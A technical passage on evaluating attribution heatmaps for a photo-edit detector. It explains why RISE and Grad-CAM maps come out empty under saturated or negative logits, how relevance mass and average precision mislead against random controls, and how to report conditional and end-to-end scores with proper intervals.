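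Pixel average precision could have used the same ranking, because Kuturin and colleagues' version sorts pixels by signed score. But their main localisation results include only maps with positive relevance, so RISE's pixel average precision of 0.459 and pointing score of 0.800 come from five photographs. The team does not use either score for ranking.

### The same ranking with different relevance mass

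Relevance mass on those five maps was only 0.088, although the highest point fell inside the edit on four of them. The edits may have been small, but RISE can also produce low mass with a correctly placed peak even when they aren't. In the next table, only the constant in the four-patch detector changes, and patch 1 counts as the edited region.

| Constant | Logit of the photograph | RISE scores | Relevance mass |
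|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −5 | −5.5, −6, −6.5, −6.5 | undefined |
| −2.8 | 0.2 | −0.3, −0.8, −1.3, −1.3 | undefined |
| −2.2 | 0.8 | 0.3, −0.2, −0.7, −0.7 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 11 | 10.5, 10, 9.5, 9.5 | 0.27 |

After centring, every row would have a relevance mass of 0.67. Without centring, the ratio is undefined at first, then a perfect 1, then close to 0.25 as one reads down the rows. Patch 1 covers 0.25 of the image, and the ratio approaches that value because a large positive offset gives every patch nearly equal credit, even though the peak stays in the right place.

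Explaining the probability instead of the logit avoids empty RISE maps, since a probability is never negative. For the detector with the constant −8, relevance mass is then 0.34 for "fake". For "real", the probability stays above 0.99 whatever the mask hides, so relevance mass is 0.2497 and gives almost no information about the patches.

### When centring only amplifies noise

Centring the logits works better before averaging than after. In the four-patch example with 1,000 masks, the number of copies that keep each patch varies slightly by chance. Since every copy contributes a logit of around −6.5, this variation gives the scores for patches 3 and 4 a standard error of about 0.21. Subtracting the average logit from each copy's logit before averaging reduces this error to about 0.035, whereas subtracting −6.5 from the finished map doesn't change it.

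If the masks barely affect the detector, there is no ranking of patches to recover. Suppose the logit stays at −8 except for random variation of about 0.01 unrelated to the patches. With 1,000 masks, the centred scores would be about 0.0003 in size, and the usual rescaling would show the largest at full brightness. The map would have positive relevance and a defined relevance mass, but both would come from noise.

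An evaluator can recompute the map with a new set of masks and compare the rankings. If they disagree, centring has only made the noise visible. Agreement alone isn't enough to trust the ranking, because blur can leave visible seams that shift the logit the same way each time. The ranking should therefore also pass a deletion test that uses a replacement other than blur.

### Noise scores the region's share of the area

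Even a map of random noise has a relevance mass above zero. If every pixel has the same expected positive score, a region that covers 12% of the image receives about 12% of the total. The edits that Kuturin and colleagues used cover 12.1% of the frame on average, and their random map had a relevance mass of 0.1245 when they stretched it over the whole frame.

A partly informative map lies between this floor and 1. Let $S$ be the positive relevance from a real signal, all of it inside the region, and $N$ the positive relevance from noise spread evenly over the image. If the region covers a share $a$ of the area, the relevance mass is

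$$\frac{S + aN}{S + N}.$$

With $a = 0.12$, the result is 0.56 when signal and noise are equal, 0.20 when the signal is a tenth of the noise, and 0.12 when there is no signal. Local saturation can cause this drop by flattening the response to the patches while rounding errors and blur seams stay the same size.

A random map's relevance mass also depends on the crop. The detector receives only the central square of each photograph, but the team's program first spread the maps over the full photograph. Placing them inside the square raised the random map's relevance mass from 0.1245 to 0.1715, because the edits fill more of the square than of the full photograph. The compact-region map's relevance mass rose from 0.289 to 0.402 with the same detector and masks. A relevance mass therefore means little without the value for a random map on the same photographs and crop.

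Against that floor, relevance mass hardly registered the change of detector that decided the deletion test.

| Map | One-sided detector, 100 photographs | Matched detector, 200 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (control) | 0.179 | 0.168 |
| Image edges (control) | 0.271 | 0.252 |
| Occlusion | 0.272 | 0.287 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.220 | 0.207 |
| Vision-transformer Grad-CAM | 0.076 | 0.084 |

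Occlusion, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients beat the random map in the deletion test only on the matched detector, but their relevance mass is almost the same on both detectors. The controls show that the two samples differ slightly. Unlike RISE, these methods measure changes or slopes in the logit, so they can find positive relevance in a photograph with a strongly negative logit. They also stay close to the edge map, which is computed without the detector.

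The choice of reference region can limit the score of a map that correctly marks the edited pixels. Kuturin and colleagues compared the mask given to each editing tool with the pixels that actually changed. For the 183 edits made with OpenAI's image model, the median share of the changed area outside the mask was 34.5%. For a photograph at that median, a map that spread its relevance evenly over exactly the changed pixels would score only 0.655. The medians for the other two tools were 1.14% and 0.19%, so the mix of editing tools can affect the average score as much as the choice of map.

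High confidence alone does not ruin localisation. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested attribution maps for a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes. It measured relevance rank accuracy, which for a reference region of K pixels is the share of the K top-ranked pixels that fall inside the region. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the average was 0.72 over all correct answers and 0.76 over those with a probability above 0.99999. For integrated gradients, it was 0.53 and 0.56. Restricting the test to regions of more than 1,000 pixels raised the average for integrated gradients to 0.65, so region size mattered more than confidence.

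### Cutting the background before display

Heatmap software often hides low scores so that a viewer sees a few clear areas. Hiding these scores can raise relevance mass without adding any information.

| | Edited patch A | Outside patch C | Edited patch B | Seven other outside patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 each |
| After keeping the top 20% | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 each |

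The original relevance mass is 14/34, or 0.41. Keeping only the top two patches raises it to 10/16, or 0.63, because the cut removes more relevance outside the edit than inside it. Average precision falls from 0.83 to 0.60, if the program counts tied patches together, because patch B drops from third in the ranking to a tie with seven unedited patches.

Kuturin and colleagues measured the same trade-off on the region-ensemble map that they would show to moderators. The display version suppresses scores below the map's 80th percentile. Over the 368 edited photographs, excluding one or two without a usable map, this suppression raised relevance mass from 0.278 to 0.476 and lowered pixel average precision from 0.486 to 0.434. The pointing score barely changed, from 0.493 to 0.495, because the suppression does not move the map's highest point.

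Methods that return a small region have a similar built-in advantage. On the one-sided detector, the compact-region map had a higher relevance mass than the region ensemble (0.443 against 0.268) but a lower pixel average precision (0.337 against 0.483). Both rankings are valid, but relevance mass can be compared fairly only if every map has gone through the same cut, or none has.

### Blank maps with other causes

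An empty map from RISE still contains numbers. In a blank map every score is zero, which has several possible causes besides saturation.

Grad-CAM can produce an all-zero map because its last step applies a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero. For the four-patch detector, the map for "real" changes from (−2, −1, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 0), losing the ranking as well as the signs. In *GradCam*, a PyTorch forum thread about an all-zero map, a reply recommends inspecting the last layer's activations and gradients separately, and suggests that the gradients might be mostly negative, perhaps because the output is saturated. A saturated two-class sigmoid cannot turn positive gradients negative, because it multiplies every gradient by a positive factor, but a softmax over several classes can change their signs. The reply also mentions that Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, lets the user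 switch off the ReLU. If negative scores then appear where the map was blank, the ReLU had removed them.

The vision-transformer version of Grad-CAM returned all zeros for 7 of the 200 edited photographs on the matched detector. Clipping is again the likely cause, and saving the weighted sum before the ReLU would confirm it. The "real" verdict is probably not the main reason, since the method also failed to return a valid map for 9 of the 60 synthetic images, a higher rate. The team's validity check rejects a map that is all zeros but accepts one with no positive values, so an all-negative result counts as invalid only if the method clips it.

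A software fault produced the most extreme case. A relevance method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf multiplies a transformer's attention weights by their gradients, and on the one-sided detector it returned a blank map for all 100 edited photographs. The encoder computes the attention weights it returns separately from the ones it uses, so the returned weights cannot affect the output, and PyTorch had no gradient for them in any of the 24 layers. PyTorch still marked them as requiring gradients, so checking that mark would not have revealed the fault. The reliable check is to request the gradient for each layer and stop if it is missing. A repair would require capturing the weights that the attention block uses, which Kuturin and colleagues did not attempt.

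Cancellation can also produce zeros when the code works correctly. *CAFE* (2023) uses a small network for XNOR, a function that gives 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, two versions of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all assigned zero to both inputs, because they do not account for conflicting effects and biases. XNOR gives 1 at both (1, 1) and (0, 0), so completeness requires the scores between those two points to add up to zero, and Shapley values are also zero. But at (1, 1), setting either input to 0 lowers the output to 0, so occlusion gives each input a score of 1. Removing inputs one at a time therefore exposes this kind of blank map, although it misses duplicated evidence.

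Finally, a map may be missing because the program crashed. At first, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients ran out of graphics memory on most of the team's images, leaving results for only 45 of 200 edited and 10 of 60 synthetic ones. The team discarded those results and ran both methods again on the full samples. A program that fills missing maps with zeros makes a crash look like a blank explanation, so it should store any error message with the map.

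### What evaluation software does with these maps

Quantus is an open-source Python toolkit that scores attribution maps with many published metrics. Its description on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, calls relevance mass "relevance mass accuracy" and defines it as a ratio of positive attributions. An empty map has no positive attributions, so the ratio is 0/0. Python's numerical library NumPy returns "not a number" for this division and issues a runtime warning.

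The toolkit's documentation also describes a normalisation function that divides a map by its largest absolute score. A blank map again gives 0/0. An all-negative map still has no positive relevance after the division. The RISE scores above, for example, become −0.85, −0.92, −1 and −1.

Quantus has warning functions for an empty reference region and for a perturbation that changed nothing, but its 2024 documentation lists none for an empty attribution map. *Tutorial INVICTA Spring School 2024* (Hedström, 2024) demonstrates the toolkit in a notebook that switches off runtime warnings, and anyone who copies that setting would also miss NumPy's warning about 0/0.

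Another library's formula has the opposite problem, because it can return an ordinary-looking score for an empty map. xaitimesynth's *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions*, a guide for time-series data, divides the sum of scores inside the region by the sum of all scores, without first removing negative ones. For the RISE map, this gives −5.5/−24.5, or 0.22, if patch 1 is the region. Because the minus signs cancel, patch 4, the least relevant, would get a better score of 0.27. A map of (2, −1, 0, 0) would score 2 for patch 1, outside the guide's stated range of 0 to 1.

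*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods*, a study of language models, also measures the fraction of positive relevance inside a reference region, but it avoids the all-negative case by explaining the difference between the logits of two verb forms. If that difference is positive and the relevance scores add up to it, at least one score must be positive. The map can still be wrong if patches get credit for a constant. In the four-patch detector, a variant of relevance propagation that leaves the constant out of its denominator would divide the +5 in favour of "real" between patches 1 and 2, although both are evidence against "real". If the constant instead keeps its own +8, the patches get −2 and −1, and the map has no positive relevance.

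Ranking metrics don't need positive scores. Quantus includes the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a random pixel inside the region outranks a random pixel outside it, counting ties as half. By default, Quantus does not take absolute values for this metric, so the RISE map gets a perfect 1 for patch 1. With absolute values, the patch's −5.5 becomes 5.5, the smallest score in the map, and the AUC drops to 0.

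Some metrics might even give a good score to a blank map. PnPXAI's *Metrics*, the documentation of another evaluation library, describes a complexity metric that sorts a map's attribution scores into ten bins and calculates the entropy of the result. A blank map's zeros all fall into one bin, so by that description its entropy is zero, the value for the simplest possible map.

An evaluator can find out what a particular version of a library does by testing it on a few small maps with known answers. In the table, patch 1 is the reference region, and the results assume the library does not normalise the map first.

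| Test map | Positive scores only | All scores, with signs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0.5 |
| −5.5, −6, −6.5, −6.5 | 0/0 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 3, 0, −3, 0 | 1 | 3/0 | 1 |

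## Reporting results when most maps are empty

An evaluator who finds an empty map can leave that photograph out of the average or count it as a zero. Kuturin and colleagues did both. Their conditional score averages only the valid maps with some positive relevance. Their end-to-end score averages over every photograph and assigns a zero for an invalid map, an empty map or an edit that the detector missed. They coded the rule for assigning zeros before any run, so they could not choose it after seeing which maps it favoured.

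### One set of maps, two scores

The table shows pixel average precision for three maps on the matched detector's 200 edited photographs. The conditional and end-to-end scores are as published, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Map | Conditional | End to end | Average on the 75 flagged photographs | Average on the 125 missed photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region ensemble | 0.466 | 0.200 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
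| Centred blob (control) | 0.462 | 0.175 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Random noise (control) | 0.170 | 0.060 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

All 200 maps of each kind were usable, so the only zeros come from the 125 photographs that the detector called real. For the region ensemble, the scores on the 75 flagged photographs must add up to 200 × 0.200 = 40, an average of 0.53. The conditional scores add up to 200 × 0.466 = 93.2, which leaves 53.2 for the 125 missed photographs, an average of 0.43.

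The ensemble's conditional score is level with the blob's, but the ensemble leads by 0.07 on the flagged photographs and trails by 0.03 on the missed ones. Larger edits would raise the score of almost any map, but the random map did slightly worse on the flagged photographs, so edit size probably doesn't explain the lead. The ensemble may locate an edit better when the detector reacts to it. The team published no interval for this difference, so it needs a proper test.

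In a separate run, the one-sided detector flagged only 20 of 368 edited photographs. The conditional scores were 0.489 for the ensemble and 0.491 for the blob, close to those on the matched detector. End to end, they fell to 0.032 and 0.031, and the random map scored 0.011. A perfect map of every flagged photograph would have scored only 20/368, or 0.054, end to end.

RISE's conditional score of 0.459 is an average over only the five maps that were not empty. It is about as good as the blob's, but the five scores add up to about 2.3, so RISE's end-to-end score can be at most 0.011, well below that of random noise. Its pointing score of 0.800 would be the highest in the table, ahead of the edge map's 0.650, but it comes from four hits in five maps, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.99.

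### What each rule can hide

With a conditional score, a method can be judged on its easiest inputs. Contests between medical-imaging programs have the same problem when a team submits no result for some images. *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* reports that 82% of contest tasks came with no information about how the organisers handled missing results. In the 2015 contests on outlining structures in images, 25% of the 419 losing algorithms would have come first if their makers had submitted only the most plausible results. In 9% of the 56 tasks, any team could have won by leaving out its poorest cases. An attribution method that returns a usable map only when the evidence is obvious gets the same advantage without anyone cheating.

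There are still good reasons to restrict a test to certain images. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* evaluates explanations only for correctly classified images, because its researchers care most about cases where the model "knows" the answer. They add that altering a misclassified image can raise the probability of the target class, which makes the score hard to define. For the one-sided detector, this restriction would have left four of the 100 edited photographs to evaluate.

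An end-to-end score shows what a moderator would get from the whole system, but it mixes the detector's misses with the map's quality. If a map scored 0.5 on every photograph and missed edits counted as zero, its end-to-end score would be 0.03 with the one-sided detector, which flagged 20 of 368 edits, and 0.19 with the matched one, which flagged 142. A method can also get zeros because of a harmless convention. RISE led the deletion test on edited photographs, but it gets zeros for almost all of them because its scores were negative, which centring could correct.

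Zero is also not always a bad score. According to *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, a missing case is usually given an unfavourable value, such as 0 for a metric that cannot be negative and where higher is better. Pixel average precision is such a metric, but the advantage over a random map in a deletion test is not, because zero there means "as good as random". The vision-transformer version of Grad-CAM averaged −0.042 on its 51 valid maps of synthetic images, and scoring its nine invalid maps as zero would improve that average to −0.036. For an error measure, zero would be a perfect score. One alternative is to rank the methods on each photograph and put any method without a map last.

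Some benchmarks change the method so that fewer maps are empty. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) counts only positive attribution and uses absolute values in its class activation maps for transformers, because the maps "would otherwise often be empty". This gives the benchmark something to score for every method, but absolute values also make evidence against a class look like evidence for it. A benchmark that does this should report how many maps were empty before the change.

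Neither average is enough by itself, and the choice between them can change which method ranks first. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* cites two studies in which rankings were highly sensitive to how the evaluators combined the scores. A report should therefore give both averages and state the number of usable maps beside the conditional average. The average over flagged photographs with usable maps is a useful third number because multiplying it by the share of such photographs gives the end-to-end score exactly.

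### What to report, and in what order

The report starts with the detector's outputs, because they are quick to measure and may make the rest unnecessary. For each photograph, the evaluator saves the logit of the intact image, the logit after replacing the whole image, and the highest and lowest logits under the masks. The report then gives the number of verdicts of each kind, the spread of the logits, how far full replacement moves them, and how many verdicts change under any mask. The first two logits take two forward passes per photograph, whereas Kuturin and colleagues' program took 45 seconds to make each occlusion map, or about two and a half hours for 200 photographs.

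The results next list the numbers of failed, blank, empty and usable maps for each method, because failed, blank and empty maps have different causes. Photographs known to be real need separate counts, because an empty map for "fake" is the correct result for them. The two averages follow, with those counts beside them.

The report then compares each map with trivial controls on the same photographs, which is established practice in other fields. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists a significance check against random or naive explanations and cites 15 works that use one. *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification* uses an untrained network and two edge filters as controls. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* treats a random map as the lower bound for any reasonable method,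 but notes that a method can fall below it by highlighting parts that don't help distinguish the classes.

*On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) applies the idea to networks that classify the nodes of a graph. It compares gradient maps that select 10% of edges with random maps that select the same share. Only a small subset of the eight methods tested consistently beat the random maps. The study lists two other methods as excluded instead of scoring them zero, because they did not provide the gradients the test needs. This is a sensible rule for methods that cannot run at all.

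Kuturin and colleagues used random noise as the control for the deletion test, but it may not be the strongest control. On the matched detector's edited photographs, the centred blob averaged 0.037 higher than random noise. Two of the twelve maps that passed beat random noise by only 0.045 and 0.051, so they might not beat the blob. The report should give the paired difference from every control.

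The result also depends on the mix of photographs. On the one-sided detector, the ensemble and the blob scored about the same overall, but the ensemble scored 0.098 higher [+0.026, +0.169] on edits covering 1% to 5% of the frame and 0.160 lower [−0.238, −0.093] on edits covering more than 35%. Large edits nearly always include the centre, so a collection with more of them would raise the blob's score relative to the ensemble's.

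The intervals should treat each scene as one observation, because the 368 edited photographs came from only 217 scenes, one of which supplied seven. To cluster by scene, a program averages the results within each scene, draws 217 scenes at random with replacement and takes their mean. It repeats the draw 2,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the means. With clustering, one of the team's localisation results lost significance. The compact-region map's deficit against the blob on small edits went from −0.082 [−0.147, −0.017] to −0.074 [−0.150, +0.001]. Clustering also raised the random map's pointing score from 0.068 to 0.112 by giving each scene equal weight, so maps and controls need the same clustering.

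The deletion test should then be run again with a second replacement. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with theory and examples, that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion and insertion tests depends heavily on the replacement. On the one-sided detector, changing the replacement reversed the sign of several averages. A claim that a map beats a control should hold under both replacements.

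The sample heatmaps need a common scale. Kuturin and colleagues scale each map in their comparison figure to its own range, and they note in the caption that a panel shows where relevance concentrates but not how much there is.

Each method needs its own scale, shared across all its maps, because occlusion's differences and RISE's averages are not comparable. Even then, equal brightness may not mean equal importance. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) lists two unsettled questions: whether a score of 5 means the same on two samples, and whether a score of 0 marks an uninformative part.

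### A sample report

The following report uses the matched detector's results on 200 edited photographs. The first table describes the detector and the test.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Explained score | Raw logit, before the sigmoid and calibration |
| Rule for a "fake" verdict | Logit above 0 |
| Verdicts | 75 "fake", 125 "real" |
| Spread of the logits | Not published |
| Change in the logit when the whole photograph is blurred | Not published |
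| Verdicts that change under the masks | Not published |
| Second replacement | Not run on this detector |
| Scale of the sample heatmaps | Each map scaled to its own range |

The second table describes the maps. Square brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Item | Region ensemble | RISE | Centred blob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed, blank, empty and usable maps | 0, 0, 0, 200 | 0, 0, 195, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 200 |
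| Pixel average precision, conditional | 0.466 [0.425, 0.506] | 0.459 [0.295, 0.631] | 0.462 [0.420, 0.504] |
| Pixel average precision, end to end | 0.200 [0.159, 0.242] | Not published, at most 0.011 | 0.175 [0.137, 0.213] |
| Deletion advantage over random noise | +0.155 [+0.124, +0.193] | +0.177 [+0.148, +0.208] | +0.037 [−0.055, +0.098] |
| Deletion advantage over the blob | Not published | Not published | – |
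| Intervals clustered by scene | Not published for this run | Not published for this run | Not published for this run |

The missing logits are the most serious gap, because they would show whether the 125 "real" verdicts came from a flat output or from one that varied but stayed negative. Readers cannot check the logits themselves, because the team keeps the raw results of each run outside its repository.

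The rule for a verdict also needs stating, because a different threshold could change the number of misses and therefore every end-to-end score. The protocol counts a miss when the logit is not above zero, but the released detector has a decision threshold of 0.6443.

### What a null result permits

When an interval includes zero, the evaluator can say that the test showed no advantage at this sample size. Kuturin and colleagues say the same of their own results and add that such an interval does not prove that a map is empty.

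Eight methods failed the first test, on the one-sided detector's edited photographs, and later passed on the matched detector's. In all eight cases, the interval from the first test contained the advantage that the method later achieved, so the first test was too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size. Occlusion's interval, for example, ran from −0.57 to +0.23, and its later advantage was +0.176.

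An evaluator can estimate how many photographs the test would have needed to detect an advantage of 0.176. With 100 photographs, Occlusion's interval was 0.80 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.20. An 80% chance of detecting that advantage would require a standard error of about 0.063. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the test would need about 1,050 photographs if the scores stayed equally variable, but the collection has only 368.

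Narrow intervals support stronger conclusions. On the matched detector, Grad-CAM++ had an average advantage of −0.002, with an interval from −0.027 to +0.036. It failed, as occlusion did in the first test, but here the data make an advantage above 0.036 unlikely under this protocol. If the evaluator had decided beforehand that anything below 0.05 was too small to matter, they could report that the map had no useful advantage in this deletion test. The map might still contain information that a different replacement or metric would reveal.

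### Testing many maps at once

With enough tests, some worthless maps will pass, which is why the first run's two passes in 26 tests were weak evidence.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest option, divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. For 26 tests, 5% becomes 0.19%, which makes each interval about 58% wider. The two intervals that excluded zero started at or just above it, so both would include zero after the correction.

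The second run compared 17 maps on two sets of images, a total of 34 tests, so the correction widens each interval by about 62%. If the intervals stretch around their averages, all twelve passes on edited photographs and all eight on synthetic images remain. Clustering by scene would weaken this result. The largest widening the team measured from clustering was 64%, and if it applied to every map on top of the correction, seven of the twelve passes on edited photographs would remain, including RISE, occlusion and attention rollout. These figures are rough, and an evaluator with the raw data should calculate the wider intervals directly.

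Bonferroni's correction is strict because it limits the chance of even one false pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false passes among all passes. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05,$$

and accepts the first $k$ results. For the two passes in the first run to survive, the larger of their p-values would have to be at most 0.0038, and intervals that barely exclude zero imply values just below 0.05.

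*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses this procedure. It tests whether attribution scores for 116 internal features of a model match the effects of changing those features. After correction, four of eight tests remained significant with a linear model and two of seven with a small neural network. The study gives the totals as well as the successes, so readers can judge how selective the result is. For a heatmap benchmark, the total should include every method, image set and metric the evaluator tried.

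### The ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for studies that use attribution. It covers many choices that affect saturation, but only the last item names the problem.

| Item | What to report | Use when outputs are saturated |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, training and explained score | Shows whether the map explains a logit or a probability |
| R2 | What counts as a part, and how the display transforms the scores | Reveals rescaling, clipping and absolute values |
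| R3 | Baseline | Identifies the comparison, but not the baseline's score |
| R4 | Meaning of a missing part | Identifies the replacement |
| R5 | Path or sampling design | Shows whether a path method took enough steps |
| R6 | Mathematical properties of the method | Tells the reader whether the scores should add up to a known total |
| R7 | Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty | Helps separate small scores from sampling noise |
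| R8 | A test with random weights or shuffled labels | Shows whether the map depends on what the model learned |
| R9 | One faithfulness metric and one stability metric | Tests the map, but without a required control |
| R10 | Known failure modes | Includes gradient saturation |

R1 deals well with output saturation, and R3, R5 and R10 help with local saturation. Sarpong and Commey give an example report on integrated gradients that specifies the logit, a blurred baseline and 200 steps, and notes that gradient saturation is possible. They suggest addressing saturation with more steps or a version of DeepLIFT, but neither can help when the decision is nearly constant.

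No item on the checklist covers how the outputs vary across a set of images, how many maps were empty, or how many verdicts the perturbations changed. Researchers could therefore complete the checklist and report RISE's score of 0.459 without mentioning that it came from five maps. The checklist is mainly meant to make an attribution reproducible and interpretable, so it gives less guidance on averaging scores across a benchmark.

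R9 could also reward an uninformative map. In a separate run on 184 images, Kuturin and colleagues added slight noise to each image and measured how much the maps changed. Three gradient methods scored between 0.91 and 1.09, where lower means more stable. The trivial controls scored a perfect 0.00 because they ignore the image, so the noise did not change them. Sarpong and Commey's example gives an insertion score of 0.74 but none for a random map, so a reader cannot tell how good 0.74 is.

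Four additions would cover most of the gap: the spread of the outputs, the counts of unusable maps, both averages, and the results of trivial controls. Sarpong and Commey describe their checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard in the field, so it can be extended.

### What to show a user, and when to stop making maps

A moderator should never see an empty map rescaled into a bright one. If the map is valid but has no positive relevance, the screen could display: "The detector found no area that raises its score for 'fake'. This does not show that the photograph is real." If the method crashed or returned a blank map because of a fault, the message should state that no explanation is available.

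Kuturin and colleagues call an empty map on a real photograph "an honest answer", but a missed edit can produce the same empty map, as happened with 96 photographs under the one-sided detector. A message reporting an empty map should therefore include the detector's record on similar photographs. Moderators using the matched detector need to know that it missed 226 of 368 edits in testing. The team would show its region ensemble beside the verdict as a guide to location, not as an explanation, but has not tested whether the map helps moderators.

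Other displays may be more useful than a heatmap. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons rated several ways of explaining a system that identifies anatomy. On average, they rated maps of the system's certainty 4.18, numerical certainty scores 4.08, and saliency maps (another name for attribution maps) 3.62. These ratings measure satisfaction, not whether the surgeons made better decisions. Certainty can mislead when a detector is confidently wrong, as the one-sided detector was about synthetic files in their native format.

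An evaluator should stop comparing heatmaps and examine the detector if it calls most known fakes real, or if replacing the whole photograph barely changes the logit. The evaluator should then vary properties that no patch can represent, such as file format, compression and image size, and check whether the real and fake training images were collected or processed differently. If one of these changes reverses many verdicts, the training data need to be fixed before any map is worth showing.

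If the detector catches known fakes and its logit responds to the masks, but one attribution method returns empty maps, the evaluator should check that method first. The evaluator can centre RISE's logits or save Grad-CAM's scores before the ReLU, then repeat the deletion test.
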